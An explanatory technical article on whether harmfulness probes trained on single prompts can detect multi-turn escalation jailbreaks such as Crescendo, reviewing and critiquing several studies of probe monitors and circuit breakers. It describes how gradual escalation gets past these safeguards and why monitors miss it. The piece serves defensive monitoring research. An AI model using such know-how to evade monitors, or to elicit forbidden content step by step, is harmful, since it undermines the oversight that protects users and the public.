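# Using harmfulness probes trained on single prompts to detect multi-turn escalation attacks

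## Harmfulness probes and escalating conversations

A harmfulness probe is a small classifier that uses a large language model's internal state to score how harmful a request, or the model's answer to it, is. AI companies and researchers use such probes as monitors. The language model already computes its internal state to answer, so the only added computation is the probe's own. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this is less than one ten-thousandth of the computation a second language model would need to check the same requests. They built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

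Most published harmfulness probes are trained on single prompts, some harmful and some harmless. They may miss a conversation in which a user works toward a forbidden answer over many messages, none of which looks alarming. Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about why, and the cause determines whether a developer should change the threshold, the training data or the probe itself.

### Activations and linear probes

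A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has an activation for every token, which is a vector (a list of numbers). The vector's length depends on the model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used vectors of 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 in two larger Qwen models. Like most people who train probes, he took them from the residual stream, the running sum of all layer outputs so far.

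A linear probe turns an activation h into a single number:

s = w · h + b

The weight vector w has the same length as h. The dot product multiplies w and h coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, and b is a constant offset. The probe's only learned parameters are w and b.

Researchers commonly fit w in one of two ways. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b until these probabilities match the "harmful" and "benign" labels on the training prompts as closely as possible, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small. The other method sets w to the difference between the mean activation of the harmful prompts and that of the benign prompts. It needs no optimisation, but it ignores how much each coordinate varies within a class. Tsatsos used the difference of means to pick a layer and logistic regression to train the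 probe at that layer. His training set was XSTest, a benchmark of 450 prompts, which is about the usual size because a few hundred labelled examples are enough to fit such a probe.

The score depends only on the part of h that lies along w. Suppose, with invented numbers in two dimensions, that w = (0.5, 1), b = 0.3 and h = (2, −1). The score is 1 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.3. If h moves to (4, −2), the activation doubles in length but the score stays at 0.3, because the movement is perpendicular to w. A language model's activations can therefore encode information about a conversation that doesn't affect a given probe's score.

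A single-turn probe is trained only on isolated prompts or on single pairs of prompt and response. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) uses a typical setup. It puts each prompt into the model's chat format, runs the model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Aya-Expanse-8B) once, takes the activation at the last token of the prompt, and fits a separate logistic regression for every layer. Such a probe scores what the model has computed about the input before the model writes anything. The label can also concern the response that follows. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), for example, uses the same formula to estimate the probability that the input will elicit a harmful response.

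### Thresholds, error rates and AUROC

The monitor flags an item when its score exceeds a threshold τ, and the developer decides what follows, such as a refusal, a closer check by a larger model, or a human review. In a conversation, the probe can produce one score per turn, s_t for turn t, and a per-turn threshold flags turn t when s_t > τ.

The missed-attack rate, or false negative rate, is the share of attacks that the monitor fails to flag. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of benign items that it flags. Raising τ lowers the false-alarm rate and raises the missed-attack rate.

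Error rates for probes on conversations must specify whether they are measured per turn or per conversation. If a probe raises a false alarm on 1% of benign turns, the share of benign ten-turn conversations with at least one false alarm can be anywhere from 1% to 10%, and it would be 9.6% if errors on different turns were independent.

Attacks are usually rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than detections. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate per conversation would flag about a hundred harmless conversations for every real attack it caught. Kramár and colleagues accounted for this when choosing τ by minimising a weighted average of errors, with a weight of 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a hard negative. A hard negative is a benign item on a sensitive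 topic that resembles an attack, such as a student's question about how a well-known data breach happened.

AUROC (or AUC), the third common measure, is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random benign one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. If the scores of both classes are normally distributed with equal standard deviations, and the means are d′ standard deviations apart, then AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Separations of one, two and three standard deviations give AUROCs of 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98. Researchers like AUROC because it captures how well a probe discriminates "independently of classification threshold" (*Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, 2026).

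Because AUROC does not depend on the threshold τ, it can be a poor guide to how a monitor will perform in deployment. If every escalating attack scores 2 points lower than the single harmful prompts the developer used to set τ, but still higher than every benign conversation, the AUROC is 1 even though the monitor may flag nothing.

Tsatsos found a less extreme version of this between two sets of single prompts. He set τ so that each probe caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The same τ caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench, because they scored lower. The probes' default threshold of zero, where the estimated probability of harm is one half, caught 59% to 81% of them but also flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's benign but harmful-sounding prompts. So thresholds transfer poorly even between sets of single prompts.

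### How a chat looks to the model

A chat window shows messages separately, but the model receives the whole conversation as one sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide explains that software converts the list of messages into this sequence, using control tokens to mark who is speaking and where each message ends. Each model family has its own format, and a model performs much worse with the wrong control tokens.

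Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation lists the special tokens for that model family. A pair of header tokens encloses the role of each message (system, user, assistant, or tool output), and an end-of-turn token closes the turn. Qwen and Gemma models use different strings for the same purpose. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, therefore define the positions where they read activations by function, to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. The last message token is the final token of the user's message, and the end-of-turn token is the marker immediately after it. Activations at the two positions can carry different information, so the choice between them affects what a probe detects.

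### Escalation attacks

An escalation attack is a conversation that moves in individually mild steps towards a request that the model would refuse if the user asked directly. For example, a user might ask about a period of history, then about how people of that time improvised what they lacked, then about one particular item they made that the model would refuse to give instructions for. The model answers each question as it would answer a student. The user's fourth message is "how did they do that?", which asks for those instructions without naming the item.

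Taken alone, that message is harmless and hardly even a request, since it doesn't identify "they" or "that". Read after the first three turns, it is a request for the forbidden instructions, yet the user never wrote a sentence that a filter for harmful requests would have reason to block.

Three frameworks supply most of the test conversations in this field. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, which opens with a general question and escalates gradually by referring back to the model's replies. ActorAttack builds a network of fictional actors linked to the harmful goal and approaches the goal through them, holding back the harmful content until late in the conversation. X-Teaming uses several cooperating AI agents that plan an attack and then carry it out turn by turn. A language model can play the attacker in all three, so researchers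 can generate thousands of conversations.

Some multi-turn attacks in the literature end more explicitly than the schematic one. The synthetic attacks of Kramár and colleagues begin with harmless or ambiguous questions about cybersecurity and escalate until they are explicitly malicious. The matching hard negatives discuss the same topics over several turns without becoming explicitly malicious. A probe that detects the synthetic attacks from their explicit last messages might still miss an attack that ends with "how did they do that?"

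### A probe run in context is not memoryless

People often explain the success of these attacks by saying that safety filters look at one message at a time. This is correct for a filter that receives only the latest message, but not for a probe that runs inside the conversation. *PsychoPass* (2026) describes single-message filtering as Crescendo's premise, and *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) concludes that a detector must reason over the dialogue history because scoring a single prompt cannot capture intent split across turns.

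The reason lies in how a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, computes its activations. At each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every token draw on the tokens before it. The activation of a token late in the conversation is thus a function of everything up to that point. Write m_1, m_2 and so on for the user's messages and r_1, r_2 and so on for the replies. At turn 4 a probe in context reads

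h_4 = F(m_1, r_1, m_2, r_2, m_3, r_3, m_4)

while a filter that receives only the last message has F(m_4) to work with. For the schematic attack, F(m_4) is the activation of an idle question, and no threshold or training could make it informative. The first expression at least can contain what "that" refers to, and the model must have worked this out somewhere if its answer is on topic. The dependence on history is real, too: Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, found that the activations of one and the same reply change as earlier turns join the input.

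"Single-turn" can describe either the data used to train a probe or the text the model processes when the probe runs. A developer can train a probe on isolated prompts and still run it on the full conversation, which requires no extra computation because the model processes the history anyway. But the probe learned its direction w from prompts with no earlier turns, so harm that builds up over several turns may not move the activation h along w.

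### How a conversation differs from a training prompt

When a single-turn probe does fail on an escalation attack, several differences between the conversation and the training prompts could be responsible.

One difficulty is that the last message refers back to earlier text. Training prompts state their request in full, whereas the meaning of "how did they do that?" depends on what came before. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) includes a related type of example in the training data for its multi-turn detector, in which a harmless discussion ends with a demand to rewrite the earlier text in a harmful form. The model may work out what the last message refers to but not represent it at the token the probe reads.

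The wording of an escalating conversation is also milder throughout than that of a single harmful prompt. This matters because probes respond to vocabulary as well as to harmful meaning. Tsatsos's probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on XSTest, whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, and by 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench. He also cites earlier work by Wang and colleagues in which probes for malicious inputs relied on trigger words and instructional phrasing. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations* reports a similar weakness in a probe for self-harm content. The posts that the probe missed on one of two datasets were mostly figurative or metaphorical, or appeared in legal, news or pop-culture contexts. Escalation attacks consist largely of such indirect phrasing.

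Benign text also surrounds the harmful part, which lowers the score of a probe that averages over all tokens. For example, if 20 tokens score 4 and the other 380 score −1, the average is −0.75, well on the benign side of zero. The linear averaging probe of Kramár and colleagues missed 14% of short attack prompts and 99% of attacks embedded in very long stretches of code. The long prompts contained far more padding than a ten-turn chat does, so the result illustrates the mechanism but is a poor guide to the size of the effect in ordinary conversations. A probe that reads a single token avoids the averaging, though the activation at that token still depends on the surrounding text.

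A single-turn probe is also trained on activations near the start of a text, whereas in a conversation the message to be scored may come after thousands of tokens. Position alone might shift activations, whatever the earlier turns contain. To separate the effect of position from that of the earlier turns' content, Husieva and Alvarez placed plain harmful requests after harmless filler turns, matching the depth of a real attack but not its content.

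Finally, the harm may appear only in the model's reply. In the schematic conversation, the model writes all the dangerous sentences, so a probe on the user's messages has to predict them. Probes on the output avoid this problem but raise a labelling problem. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes linear probes that run while the model writes. They are trained with one label for the whole exchange, although much of any harmful exchange comes before the harmful content.

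All five are hypotheses, and an attack can involve several at once. They lead to different predictions, which the experiments on multi-turn data can test. If mild wording only lowers the scores, attacks should still rank above benign conversations, and a lower threshold would catch them at a tolerable false-alarm rate. If context moves the signal away from w, the old probe's AUROC should fall, but a new probe fitted to the same activations should do well. The most worrying possibility is that the model comes to represent the exchange as harmless. A better threshold would not help then, and retraining would help only if some trace of the harm remained in the activations.

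## The view that conversation history makes harmful answers look benign

The main evidence that a model comes to represent an escalation attack as harmless is an experiment that Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft presented at an ICML workshop in July 2025. They argue that Crescendo keeps the model in a "benign" region of its activation space. Because the attacker never openly asks for anything harmful, the model complies each time. By the last turn, the context contains everything the model needs to write the forbidden answer, and the activations of that answer still resemble those of harmless text. If this is right, a single-turn probe can miss the attack even when it is applied to the entire harmful answer.

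### Circuit breakers and Crescendo

The team wanted to explain why a strong defence against single prompts did so badly against conversations. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, had fine-tuned language models so that harmful text no longer produced the activations that lead to a harmful answer. They kept a frozen copy of the original model and trained a second copy on two sets of text. On the harmful set, which consists of short harmful requests and answers written by an uncensored model, the training minimises

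ReLU(cos(h_orig, h_new))

Here h_orig and h_new are the two copies' activations on the same text, cos is the cosine of the angle between them, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The loss is zero once the new activations are perpendicular to the old ones. On the other set, of ordinary conversations and refusals, the training minimises the distance ‖h_orig − h_new‖ so that the model keeps behaving as before. A model with circuit breakers tends to become incoherent when it starts on a harmful answer. When Bullwinkel and colleagues asked such a model directly for a blog post promoting self-harm, it wrote a string of disconnected words and symbols.

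Zou and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct with plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. On average, 38.1% of attempts succeeded against the original model and 3.8% against the version with circuit breakers. They limited their claim to single-turn conversations, and people soon got past the defence in longer ones. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced testers up to 30 minutes per attempt through a chat interface. The testers succeeded on 70.4% of 240 harmful tasks against Cygnet, a model that combines circuit breakers with other controls on its activations. Cygnet's developers had reported 0% for automated attacks, though Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two figures because the set-ups differ. Across all the defences they tested, about 92% of successful attacks took more than one turn.

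Bullwinkel and colleagues then automated Crescendo. They ran 20 attacks for each of ten harmful goals, with one language model as the attacker and another as the judge. The attacker had up to ten turns and could withdraw a refused message and try again up to ten times. The judge scored 54.2% of the attacks on the circuit-breaker model as successful.

Comparing 54.2% with 3.8% somewhat exaggerates the contrast, since the goals, judges and number of tries all differ. A fairer comparison is how much circuit breakers reduced success within each experiment. They cut the success of the 2024 attacks by nine tenths, but that of Crescendo by only about a sixth, from 64.2% to 54.2%. The effect also varied widely by goal. Success fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for a manual on making Molotov cocktails, but rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for instructions on converting a firearm to automatic fire. None of these four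 rates is a multiple of 5%, so the denominators cannot all have been 20, and differences of ten points on a single goal may be noise.

### One answer with more or less history

To see what the model computes during a successful attack, the team trained probes on the two sets of text that Zou and colleagues had used to build the circuit breakers. They ran 2,400 prompt-response pairs from each set through the model and kept the activations of the response tokens. Each token was one training example, labelled "harmful" if it came from the circuit-breaker set and "benign" if it came from the other. Each probe was a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, so it could learn curved boundaries that a linear probe cannot. One probe read the last layer of the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The other read layer 20 of the circuit-breaker version, one of the layers where the defence acts.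 On held-out tokens, they were right 99.7% and 99.9% of the time, respectively.

The test cases were five Crescendo conversations that the researchers wrote by hand, because the automated judge did not always share their idea of a successful attack. All five succeeded against the circuit-breaker model. The goals were a Molotov cocktail manual, a blog post promoting self-harm, a methamphetamine recipe, a phishing email and the firearm conversion. For each conversation the team kept the final harmful answer r_n fixed and varied how many of the most recent turns, k, the model processed:

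- k = 1: m_n, r_n
- k = 2: m_(n−1), r_(n−1), m_n, r_n
- k = n: the whole conversation

They then counted the share of tokens in the answer r_n that the probe classified as harmful. The answer has the same words in every condition, so any change in that share must come from the text before it.

In both models the share tended to fall as k grew. The sharpest drop usually came between k = 1 and k = 2, when one earlier exchange was added to the context. With the whole conversation in context, the answer tokens lay closer to the benign training data than to the harmful data. Only the firearm conversation lacked the sharp early drop. The researchers suggest that it may lie outside the range of harmful examples in the training set, in which case the probe's classification of it would mean little at any k.

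A two-dimensional projection of the activations shows a similar shift. For the circuit-breaker model, the final answers mostly overlap with the benign training examples when they follow the full conversation, and move towards the harmful examples when they follow a direct request. The shift is much less clear for the original model, because the two plotted dimensions capture only 6.7% of the variance and barely separate even the harmful and benign training examples.

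### What in the history matters

The experiment with k shows that history lowers the harmful share, but it doesn't show which part of the history does so. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore compared four contexts for the same final answer.

| Text before the final answer | What it isolates | Share of answer tokens classed as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | Baseline | Low |
| The same text pasted into one user message | Whether it matters that the earlier replies appear as the model's own | Nearly identical to the baseline |
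| The full conversation with the model's earlier replies masked | What those replies add to the user's messages | Higher in some conversations, such as the methamphetamine one; little changed in others |
| A single direct request for the attack's goal | The effect of asking openly | Consistently and clearly higher |

Pasting the conversation, with its mild lead-up, into one long prompt has much the same effect on the probe, so the boundaries between turns hardly matter. The circuit-breaker model also gave harmful answers to four of the five pasted conversations, refusing only the firearm one. Pasting is a poor method of attack, because the attacker would have to write the model's replies as well, but these results make "multi-turn" a slightly misleading name for the problem.

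The masking result is harder to interpret. Masking stops the tokens of the final answer from attending to the model's earlier replies. In the methamphetamine conversation this raised the harmful share, so the model's own cooperative text had helped to make the answer look benign. Where masking changed little, the researchers suspect that the user's messages were the main reason the answer looked benign. But if the mask blocks only the direct link from the final answer to the earlier replies, the later user messages can still attend to those replies, and the final answer can attend to those messages. Masking would then understate how much the replies contribute.

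The probe's rating of the last answer in the Crescendo conversation changes most when a direct request replaces the earlier turns. The probe rates the answer as harmful after "Write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail", but as mostly benign after a series of questions about Finland's defences in the Winter War.

Work on other concepts makes this kind of shift more plausible. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions, with no earlier conversation in context. After three short exchanges in which the user declared an "opposite day", the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. A probe for ethical questions flipped in the same way. The team then added opposite-day examples to the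 training data to make the factuality probe more robust, but its scores still reversed during a conversation about chakras and another about the model's consciousness. The scores reversed only for questions on the conversation's topic, while those for general science questions stayed roughly the same.

That pattern is a reason to doubt that activations drift just because a text gets longer. It also matches the pasted conversations in one respect, since replaying a script written by another model was enough to cause the reversal. However, Lampinen and colleagues tested few conversations and did not test a harmfulness probe. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and small in the 4-billion-parameter version, so it may not be strongest in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

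### Other explanations for the falling scores

The weakest step in the argument is inferring that the model represents the answer as benign because the probe classifies it as benign. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know how far their probe captures the model's representation of harm, rather than some other difference between the training examples and the Crescendo answers.

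One such difference is that the harmful training examples pair a short, openly harmful request with its answer, while a Crescendo answer follows a mild question. A probe could do very well on the training data by detecting traces of the openly harmful request in the activations of the answer. It would then classify fewer tokens as harmful after a Crescendo conversation, and more when the researchers put the direct request back, whether or not the model still represented the answer as harmful.

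*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) showed that a probe can fail badly for a similar reason on single prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe that separated one set of malicious prompts from ordinary instructions with 99.5% accuracy recognised only 29.0% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in AdvBench, two other standard collections. To find out what such probes had learned, the team made harmful requests harmless while keeping the grammar the same, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". A probe trained on AdvBench and ordinary instructions correctly classed only 20.6% of these rewrites as benign, but 96.0% after the team rephrased them.

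Those probes read the last token of a prompt, while Bullwinkel's probes read the answer, so the weakness may not fully apply to them. Their accuracies of 0.997 and 0.999 do not rule it out, however. The paper describes a random split over individual tokens, which would put tokens from the same answer into both the training and the test data. A probe can then score well partly because its test tokens come from answers it was trained on. Even if each answer's tokens had been kept together, the test would have covered only more text from the same two sources.

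The circuit breakers and the probe were trained on the same examples of harmful content, so the failure of circuit breakers is not independent confirmation, even though it concerns the model's behavior and involves no probe. If those examples represent harm too narrowly, both methods will fail on Crescendo for the same reason. Together, the two results establish a gap between that training set and Crescendo conversations, which is a weaker claim than that the model represents the harmful answers as benign.

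Part of the result may also come from how the conversations were selected. All five had succeeded against a model whose defence is meant to act when activations resemble those of harmful text. Attacks that produced such activations were more likely to fail, and the analysis included no failed attacks. The five conversations may therefore look more benign inside the model than a typical escalation attack. This could explain a low share of harmful tokens at the end of the conversations, but it less easily explains the steady decline with k.

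Some of the sharp drop at k = 2 may come from the text starting to make sense. At k = 1, the model processes an odd text, a vague question such as "how did they make them" followed by a long and specific answer. In the Molotov and methamphetamine conversations, the answers at k = 1 form their own cluster in the projection, and adding turns moves them towards the benign examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not run two controls that would help to settle this: a benign conversation of the same length, scored at each k, and an openly harmful request after harmless filler turns, which Husieva and Alvarez used.

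The evidence also covers only one attack method, one model family and one place where the signal was read. Husieva and Alvarez raise these limits, and their own results on three models suggest that harm in such conversations remains detectable. *HARC: Coupling Harmfulness and Refusal Directions for Robust Safety Alignment* (2026) describes three single-prompt attacks that weaken the model's harmfulness or refusal signals while it processes the prompt. With a role-play prompt called DAN and an automated rewriting method called PAIR, both signals recover strongly once the model is writing its answer. With CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, they recover only in part. If Crescendo does suppress the signal throughout the answer, it works differently from DAN and PAIR.

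### Consequences for a deployed single-turn probe

A developer who trains a probe on isolated prompt-response pairs should not expect its test accuracy to hold in long conversations. The two probes here were almost perfect on isolated pairs, but they classed most of the answer tokens as benign by the end of Crescendo conversations that produced the content the developers wanted to block. The objections above don't change this conclusion, because the probe's score falls whether the cause is the model's representation of harm or the narrowness of the training set.

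How many attacks such a probe would miss depends on the rule for raising an alarm. Zou and colleagues had tested a nearly identical probe, with the same layer, hidden sizes and training data, as a monitor on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their monitor stopped the answer as soon as any token crossed the threshold. With the threshold set to block 6.2% of ordinary requests, the same rate as the circuit-breaker model, it cut the average success rate of plain harmful requests and four single-turn attacks from 32.6% to 6.8%. Under such a rule, a falling share of tokens above the threshold need not mean a missed attack. If that share drops from 80% to 2% in a 400-token answer, eight tokens still cross the threshold and the monitor still fires. Bullwinkel and colleagues report the share of tokens but did not run the monitor on their conversations.

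The experiment also doesn't rule out that a different threshold would help. The researchers scored no benign conversations, so they had no false-alarm rate, and no AUROC to show whether the Crescendo answers still rank above harmless ones. They never fitted a probe to activations from conversations, so the experiment doesn't show whether retraining would help either. And because they probed only the answers, their results don't directly apply to probes that read the user's messages, such as those that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

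In most of the five conversations, the probe classed more of the answer as harmful when the model processed the last exchange alone than when it processed the whole history. This suggests a simple experiment in which a monitor also runs the last exchange through the model without its history and raises an alarm if either score is high. The second pass takes far more compute than the probe itself, though much less than a separate large classifier would on a long conversation. It might also raise many false alarms, for instance on a history lesson or a discussion of a crime novel that looks worse out of context. The false-alarm rate can't be estimated from these results because they cover only five attacks and no benign conversations.

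## The view that harm stays readable but in a different direction

Husieva and Alvarez (September 2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Bullwinkel and colleagues, arguing that multi-turn attacks do not work by suppressing the model's representation of harmfulness. In three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, a linear direction fitted to the late turns of attack conversations separates harmful conversations from benign ones, and the separation improves as the conversation goes on. If they are right, a single-turn probe fails because the information about harm has moved to a direction the probe does not read, and a developer could repair the probe by refitting it on conversations.

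### How a probe can miss a class that is perfectly separable

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. The developer's old probe has w = (1, 0) and b = 0, so its score is the first coordinate. The table gives the mean activation for each group of texts, and individual texts are spread evenly within 1 of that mean in each coordinate.

| Group | Mean activation | Mean score, old probe w = (1, 0) | Mean score, new probe w = (0, 1) |
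|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful single prompts | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Benign single prompts | (−3, 0) | −3 | 0 |
| Last turns of escalation attacks | (0.2, 4) | 0.2 | 4 |
| Last turns of benign chats | (0.1, −4) | 0.1 | −4 |

The old probe makes no mistakes on single prompts. On the last turns of conversations, attacks score between −0.8 and 1.2 and benign chats between −0.9 and 1.1, for an AUROC of about 0.55. With a threshold of 1.5, the probe flags no attacks. Lowering the threshold to 0 makes it flag 60% of the attacks, but also 55% of the benign chats. But the second coordinate separates the two groups perfectly. A probe with w = (1, 1) and a threshold of 0 classifies all four groups correctly, so the developer would not need separate probes for prompts and conversations.

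The activations for attacks and benign chats can therefore be separable along some direction even when the existing probe, with its fixed w, b and threshold τ, misses the attacks. Lowering τ would help only if w still ranked the attacks above the benign chats.

Activations can move like this in practice. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes fine-tuning experiments in which a model's activations crossed the boundary of a fixed harmfulness probe while the harmful behavior largely remained. Lampinen and colleagues found a more extreme case, in which factuality scores reversed. When they replayed a scripted debate in which two copies of a language model argued over whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth with the role the model was playing. Changing the sign of w would repair the probe after a single reversal, but neither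 sign was right throughout the debate.

### Four directions and four contexts

To find out whether escalation attacks behave like the third row of the table, Husieva and Alvarez fitted directions on the goals in *JailbreakBench* (2024), a benchmark of 100 harmful and 100 benign requests. Each benign request matches the topic of a harmful one. The counterpart of a request for a fake charity's business model, for example, asks for a description of businesses that illegally used charitable donations. The direction is the average difference within these pairs:

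v = (1/n) Σ (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻)

Here h_i⁺ and h_i⁻ are the activations for the harmful and benign members of pair i. With equally many of each, v equals the difference between the two class means, so subtracting within pairs adds nothing by itself. The benefit comes from using pairs that share a topic. Both members of the pair are about charity fraud, so that topic largely cancels out and v is less likely to encode it.

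The study compares four directions:

- The single-turn direction comes from sending each goal once, as a single user message. It stands in for an ordinary single-turn probe.
- The depth-matched control comes from the same plain goals placed after harmless filler turns.
- The final-turn direction comes from the last turns of attack conversations. GPT-4o played the attacker and made 20 attempts per goal with each of Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming, with at most ten turns per attempt.
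- The success-versus-failure direction compares harmful conversations with one another. An attack counts as successful if the model's last reply scores at least 0.5 on StrongREJECT, a rubric that rates harmful answers from 0 to 1.

If the single-turn direction failed only because of length and position, the depth-matched control should do as well as a direction fitted on real attacks. The success-versus-failure direction tests whether a "harmfulness" direction encodes only whether the model is about to comply.

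The researchers also varied the text that the model processes before they read its activations:

- full history: m_1, r_1, …, r_(t−1), m_t
- latest message alone: m_t
- filler: harmless exchanges, then the plain goal
- compressed: the whole conversation folded into one user message

A single-turn direction may fail because earlier turns alter the activations through attention, or because the attacker's messages look nothing like the training prompts. Comparing the full history with the latest message alone separates these explanations. Husieva and Alvarez reason that removing the history should make little difference if the second is correct. The filler context serves the same purpose as the depth-matched control. The compressed context keeps the content but removes the markers that divide it into turns, so a difference between it and the full history would suggest that the chat's structure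 matters.

### What the comparisons found

Separation between harmful and benign conversations was weak in the early turns and grew in the later ones, mostly in the middle and late layers. The full history gave the strongest separation of the four contexts, and the direction fitted on final turns did best among the directions. This pattern held broadly across the three models, even though Llama and Qwen had a safety system prompt and Gemma did not, because its chat format has no system role.

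The advantage of the full history is evidence that the wording of the latest message does not decide everything, as one would expect when an attack ends with a question like "how did they do that?" The advantage of the final-turn direction over the depth-matched control is evidence that length is not the only cause. The compressed context is harder to interpret because folding a conversation into one message removes the turn markers but also changes who appears to have written the replies and which text comes just before the token being read.

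The rise over turns is weaker evidence than it looks. An escalation attack starts with harmless messages by design, so there's little harm to detect at turn 1, and any sensible detector should do better at turn 8. Husieva and Alvarez go further and suggest that models may encode a conversation as harmful well before the attack succeeds, which would let a monitor raise an early alarm. But each turn is labeled by the attacker's goal, so an early turn can count as harmful even if its content is innocent, and a direction can predict that label from the subject alone.

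The test set is also small, with 50 harmful and 50 benign goals. With 50 independent items in each class, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.045. Repeated attempts at the same goal average out chance variation in the attacker's success, but they don't add goals. Comparisons between contexts are more precise because they reuse the same goals, but an AUROC gap of a few hundredths would still be weak evidence of a real difference.

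### Harmfulness, success and the token they are read from

The success-versus-failure directions had low cosine similarity with the harmfulness directions. They also separated their classes less well and varied more between layers. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that harmfulness and refusal are partly distinct inside the model, building on Zhao and colleagues, who found the same for single prompts. However, Husieva and Alvarez measure refusal by whether the attack failed, and an attack can fail because the model gave a vague or useless answer without refusing.

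Husieva and Alvarez state in their abstract that harmfulness becomes increasingly separable at the end-of-turn token. In their method, however, they take the harmfulness directions from the last message token and fit success against failure at the end-of-turn token. In their appendix, they also advise readers to treat results at the end-of-turn token as predictions of whether an attack succeeds. Either they also measured harmfulness at that token, or the abstract gives the wrong position. A developer who wants to copy the method can't tell from the abstract which token to read.

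The harmfulness comparison sorts conversations by goal rather than by whether the attack succeeded, which also weakens the claim that attacks leave the harm readable. The harmful class includes failed attacks, some of which probably failed because the request was obviously harmful. Such requests are also the easiest to separate from benign ones, so the average separation could be good even if successful attacks are hard to separate from benign conversations.

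In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) scored the harmfulness of single prompts from the attention patterns of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wrapped 100 harmful requests in jailbreak templates, and 27 succeeded. The successful prompts tended to score as less harmful than the failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.22 for predicting success. Husieva and Alvarez used activations, which are a different signal from attention patterns, so this AUROC doesn't carry over to their work. If the same result held for escalation attacks, though, it would help reconcile the two views of them, because Bullwinkel and colleagues examined only successful conversations.

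Some attacks also change the harmfulness signal. Among the single-prompt attacks in *HARC*, DAN lowers only the refusal signal while the model processes the prompt, whereas PAIR pushes the harmfulness signal below zero. Multi-turn attacks may well vary as much.

### How much of the separation is topic

The most serious weakness of the study is its choice of benign test goals. The training pairs match on topic, but the test goals don't. They come from WildJailbreak, the dataset released with *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which includes difficult benign prompts that use the vocabulary of unsafe requests or discuss sensitive subjects harmlessly. A few of both kinds reached the test set, such as a question about deceiving the goalkeeper in a football video game and another about the meaning of "doxxing". But most of the 50 benign goals are everyday questions, such as how to roast a turkey, what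 the entry fees are for the Grand Canyon or why Napoleon invaded Russia. By a rough count, only ten touch on a sensitive subject.

The selection procedure widened the gap. For the harmful goals, Husieva and Alvarez kept the candidates that OpenAI's moderation tool rated most harmful. They then dropped candidates that closely resembled a *JailbreakBench* goal of the same category, to keep the test goals different from the training goals. The benign half of *JailbreakBench* consists of harmless requests about crime and abuse, so this filter may have removed the benign goals that would have made the test hard.

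A conversation that leads to turkey recipes differs from one that leads to ivory smuggling in much more than harmfulness, including topic. A direction that partly encodes topic would separate the two classes better as the history grows and contains more text on the topic. Separation would then improve over turns, and be better with the full history, even if the model never represented the request as harmful.

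A probe could also separate the goals by grammar. Of the 50 benign goals, 47 end in a question mark. Only 10 of the 50 harmful goals do, since most are commands beginning with "Provide", "Share" or "Generate". A rule that calls every goal without a question mark harmful would reach an AUROC of 0.87 on these goals. The harmfulness directions come from the last message token, which is usually the punctuation mark. This affects the filler context most, because the goal appears there word for word. In the attack conversations, GPT-4o wrote the messages, so the form of the goal may have mattered much less.

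Wang and colleagues found some evidence for such shortcuts. When they projected activations onto two dimensions, malicious prompts and harmless rewrites with the same grammar fell into similar clusters, and prompts from new datasets formed clusters of their own.

In defence of the result, a direction can exploit a shortcut in the test data only if it learned something similar in training. The *JailbreakBench* pairs give it little opportunity to learn topic, and both requests in the charity example are commands. So the contrast between turkey and ivory may inflate every AUROC in the study without explaining why one direction outperforms another on the same conversations. Fitting a text-only classifier to the same transcripts, as Tsatsos did for single prompts, would show how much of the separation requires activations.

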